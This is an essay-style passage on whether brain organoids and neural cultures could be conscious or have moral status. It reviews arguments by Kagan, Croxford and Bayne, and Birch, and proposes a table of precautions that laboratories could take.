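### Why a shared description isn't a shared status

In the paper that proposed the three processing classes, Kagan and colleagues recommend describing systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, whatever their material. If a culture and a chip adapt in the same way, we should call both adaptive. They add that this "does not imply moral equivalence", because moral status may depend on other properties, and on how many of them a system has. For example, a child and a robot might learn to catch a ball by the same rule, but only the child feels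 pain when the ball hits her.

They hold that moral status generally requires consciousness, so only conscious agency could confer it. Even the most adaptive of their three classes would not be enough. In an earlier paper on biological computing, Kagan and colleagues distinguish function from experience because people with blindsight can respond to things they report not seeing. A cell culture's success at a task therefore doesn't show that it experiences anything.

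Brett Kagan holds shares in Cortical Labs, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. It seems right to separate how a system is described from its moral status. Requiring conscious *agency* is harder to defend, because it would exclude an organoid that suffered but couldn't act, and if suffering matters, it matters even in something that can't act.

### The case against feeling in organoids

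We usually judge whether others are conscious from what they do and say, and most organoids can do nothing. Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that we can't rely on a theory either, since a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness and none has general support. There is no usable test either. One candidate, the perturbational complexity index, measures how complex the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. Researchers calibrated it on people whose speech and behaviour show whether they are conscious, and nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid.

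Croxford and Bayne therefore look for constraints that most theories of consciousness should accept. They propose that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has had a body and interacted with the world. Brains that dream or hallucinate with little input have done both. Experience also shapes how a brain develops. People born with cataracts in both eyes have lasting trouble seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten, while people who develop cataracts as adults regain normal vision immediately after surgery.

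The cataracts show that a brain needs input to see well, but a child with cataracts is still conscious, so we can't infer that a brain with no input at all would feel nothing. Every brain known to be conscious has had a body, but until recently every brain of any kind had one. Croxford and Bayne accept that their constraint could be false and argue that the burden of proof lies with those who reject it.

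Their other constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't the word "dragon" unless something reads it as a word. Similarly, they argue, activity in an organoid represents nothing unless some part of the system uses it as a representation, and they think current organoids are very unlikely to be able to do this. In one study, organoids produced bursts of activity separated by quiet periods, a pattern much like that in the brains of premature babies. Croxford and Bayne reply that this pattern may only prepare a brain for later development.

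They restrict their conclusion to organoids without senses or a way to act, and leave aside those connected to computers. Their argument therefore doesn't cover the Pong cultures or the organoids that balanced a pole, which had some history of interaction, though only a few hours of pulses from a handful of electrodes.

A broader argument would exclude these systems too. An interview in Undark (2025) contrasts the view that consciousness is a pattern of brain activity with the view that only the whole human being is conscious. On the second view, an organoid can never be conscious because it is only a part. This resembles van Till and Bunnik's objection to saying that cells play or learn. But an organoid in a dish is no longer part of anyone, and the dispute is over whether it could be a very simple whole.

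### Birch's brainstem rule

*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, by contrast, calls it premature to dismiss the concern. Niikawa and colleagues go further and propose treating current organoids as conscious for now. Croxford and Bayne object that precaution requires a "reasonable suspicion" based on assumptions that most experts accept. Otherwise, we would also have to protect plants and language models, which might be conscious according to some theories.

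Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, tries to make decisions possible without settling the theory of sentience. He asks whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. A candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible. An investigation priority falls short of that but urgently needs more study.

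Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and helps control waking and sleeping. If an organoid develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, it becomes a sentience candidate, and a moratorium or an indefinite ban on making such organoids might be appropriate. He doubts that current organoids are sentient, because they have no working brainstem and experts agree that a brain-dead person isn't sentient.

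The comparison with brain death is weaker than it seems, because a brain-dead person has usually lost the use of the cortex too. The case is therefore little evidence about living cortical tissue without a brainstem. The rule is more useful as a warning than as proof that other tissue is safe. Croxford and Bayne would doubt the warning as well. In their reading of one theory that locates consciousness in the midbrain, midbrain activity matters only because it combines information about the body with information about the world, and an organoid has neither kind of information.

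Both sides can therefore agree that today's isolated organoids are probably not conscious. They disagree about whether an experiment should stop if its organoid has sleep-wake cycles but no body. Stopping seems the better policy, because few studies need such an organoid and the possible harm is serious.

### What laboratories can do now

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stated in 2021 that it knew of no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception in neural organoids that would call for specialised review. It told researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids mature or as laboratories combine several of them. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* cites the society for the view that organoids won't become conscious in the near future, but notes that, according to several theories, existing organoids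 could be conscious.

Brain organoid research still has no dedicated oversight body. Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* describes a conference held partly to discuss creating one. The organisers were the law professor Henry Greely and Sergiu Pașca, whose group transplanted organoids into rats. Greely said most participants seemed to want something to watch over the field, but they did not agree on what it should be.

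A laboratory can still match its precautions to the evidence:

| What the evidence suggests | What a laboratory could reasonably do |
|---|---|
| The tissue neither feels nor has goals of its own | follow the ordinary rules for stem cells and donors |
| It is a minimal agent without feeling | do the same, and avoid pointless damage where that costs little |
| It is an investigation priority | look regularly for warning signs, keep the tissue no larger or older than the study needs, and decide beforehand when to stop |
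| It is a sentience candidate | pause, seek outside review, and stop making such tissue unless the review finds a strong justification |
| It is a robust agent | pause and seek outside review, even without signs of feeling |

No known culture or organoid belongs in the last row, and those without a brainstem fit one of the first three. Being in a lower row doesn't settle every question about protection. Laboratories already experiment on rats, for example, which most people regard as conscious. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that what we can know about an organoid's consciousness isn't enough to determine which protections we owe it. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* takes a stricter position, arguing that an organoid with any awareness would have moral status and that growing organoids to study consciousness would wrongly use them as a mere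 means.

Precaution can also do harm. Kagan and colleagues argue that cultures could replace some animals in research on brain diseases and drugs. If a laboratory gave up a culture that probably feels nothing and used mice instead, it might cause more suffering. They prefer "anticipatory governance" to strict limits set in advance, so that researchers and the public can revise the rules as evidence arrives. They think only further work is likely to produce reliable tests for morally important properties. But that work could also create a suffering organoid before anyone has a test that would detect its suffering, so it makes sense to agree early about when research should stop.

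Calling the tissue "only a substrate" doesn't remove the need for these decisions. The neurons may have no aims in the game, but they could still be able to feel. Animals and cell donors also have a stake in the tissue. Taking neurons directly from animals means killing more animals as production grows, which is one reason Kagan and colleagues favour stem cells. Stem cells come from donors, and according to Stanford Law School, many donors gave only broad consent to how researchers would use their cells. Someone who donated skin for epilepsy research might object to neurons grown from it playing Doom, even if those neurons feel nothing.
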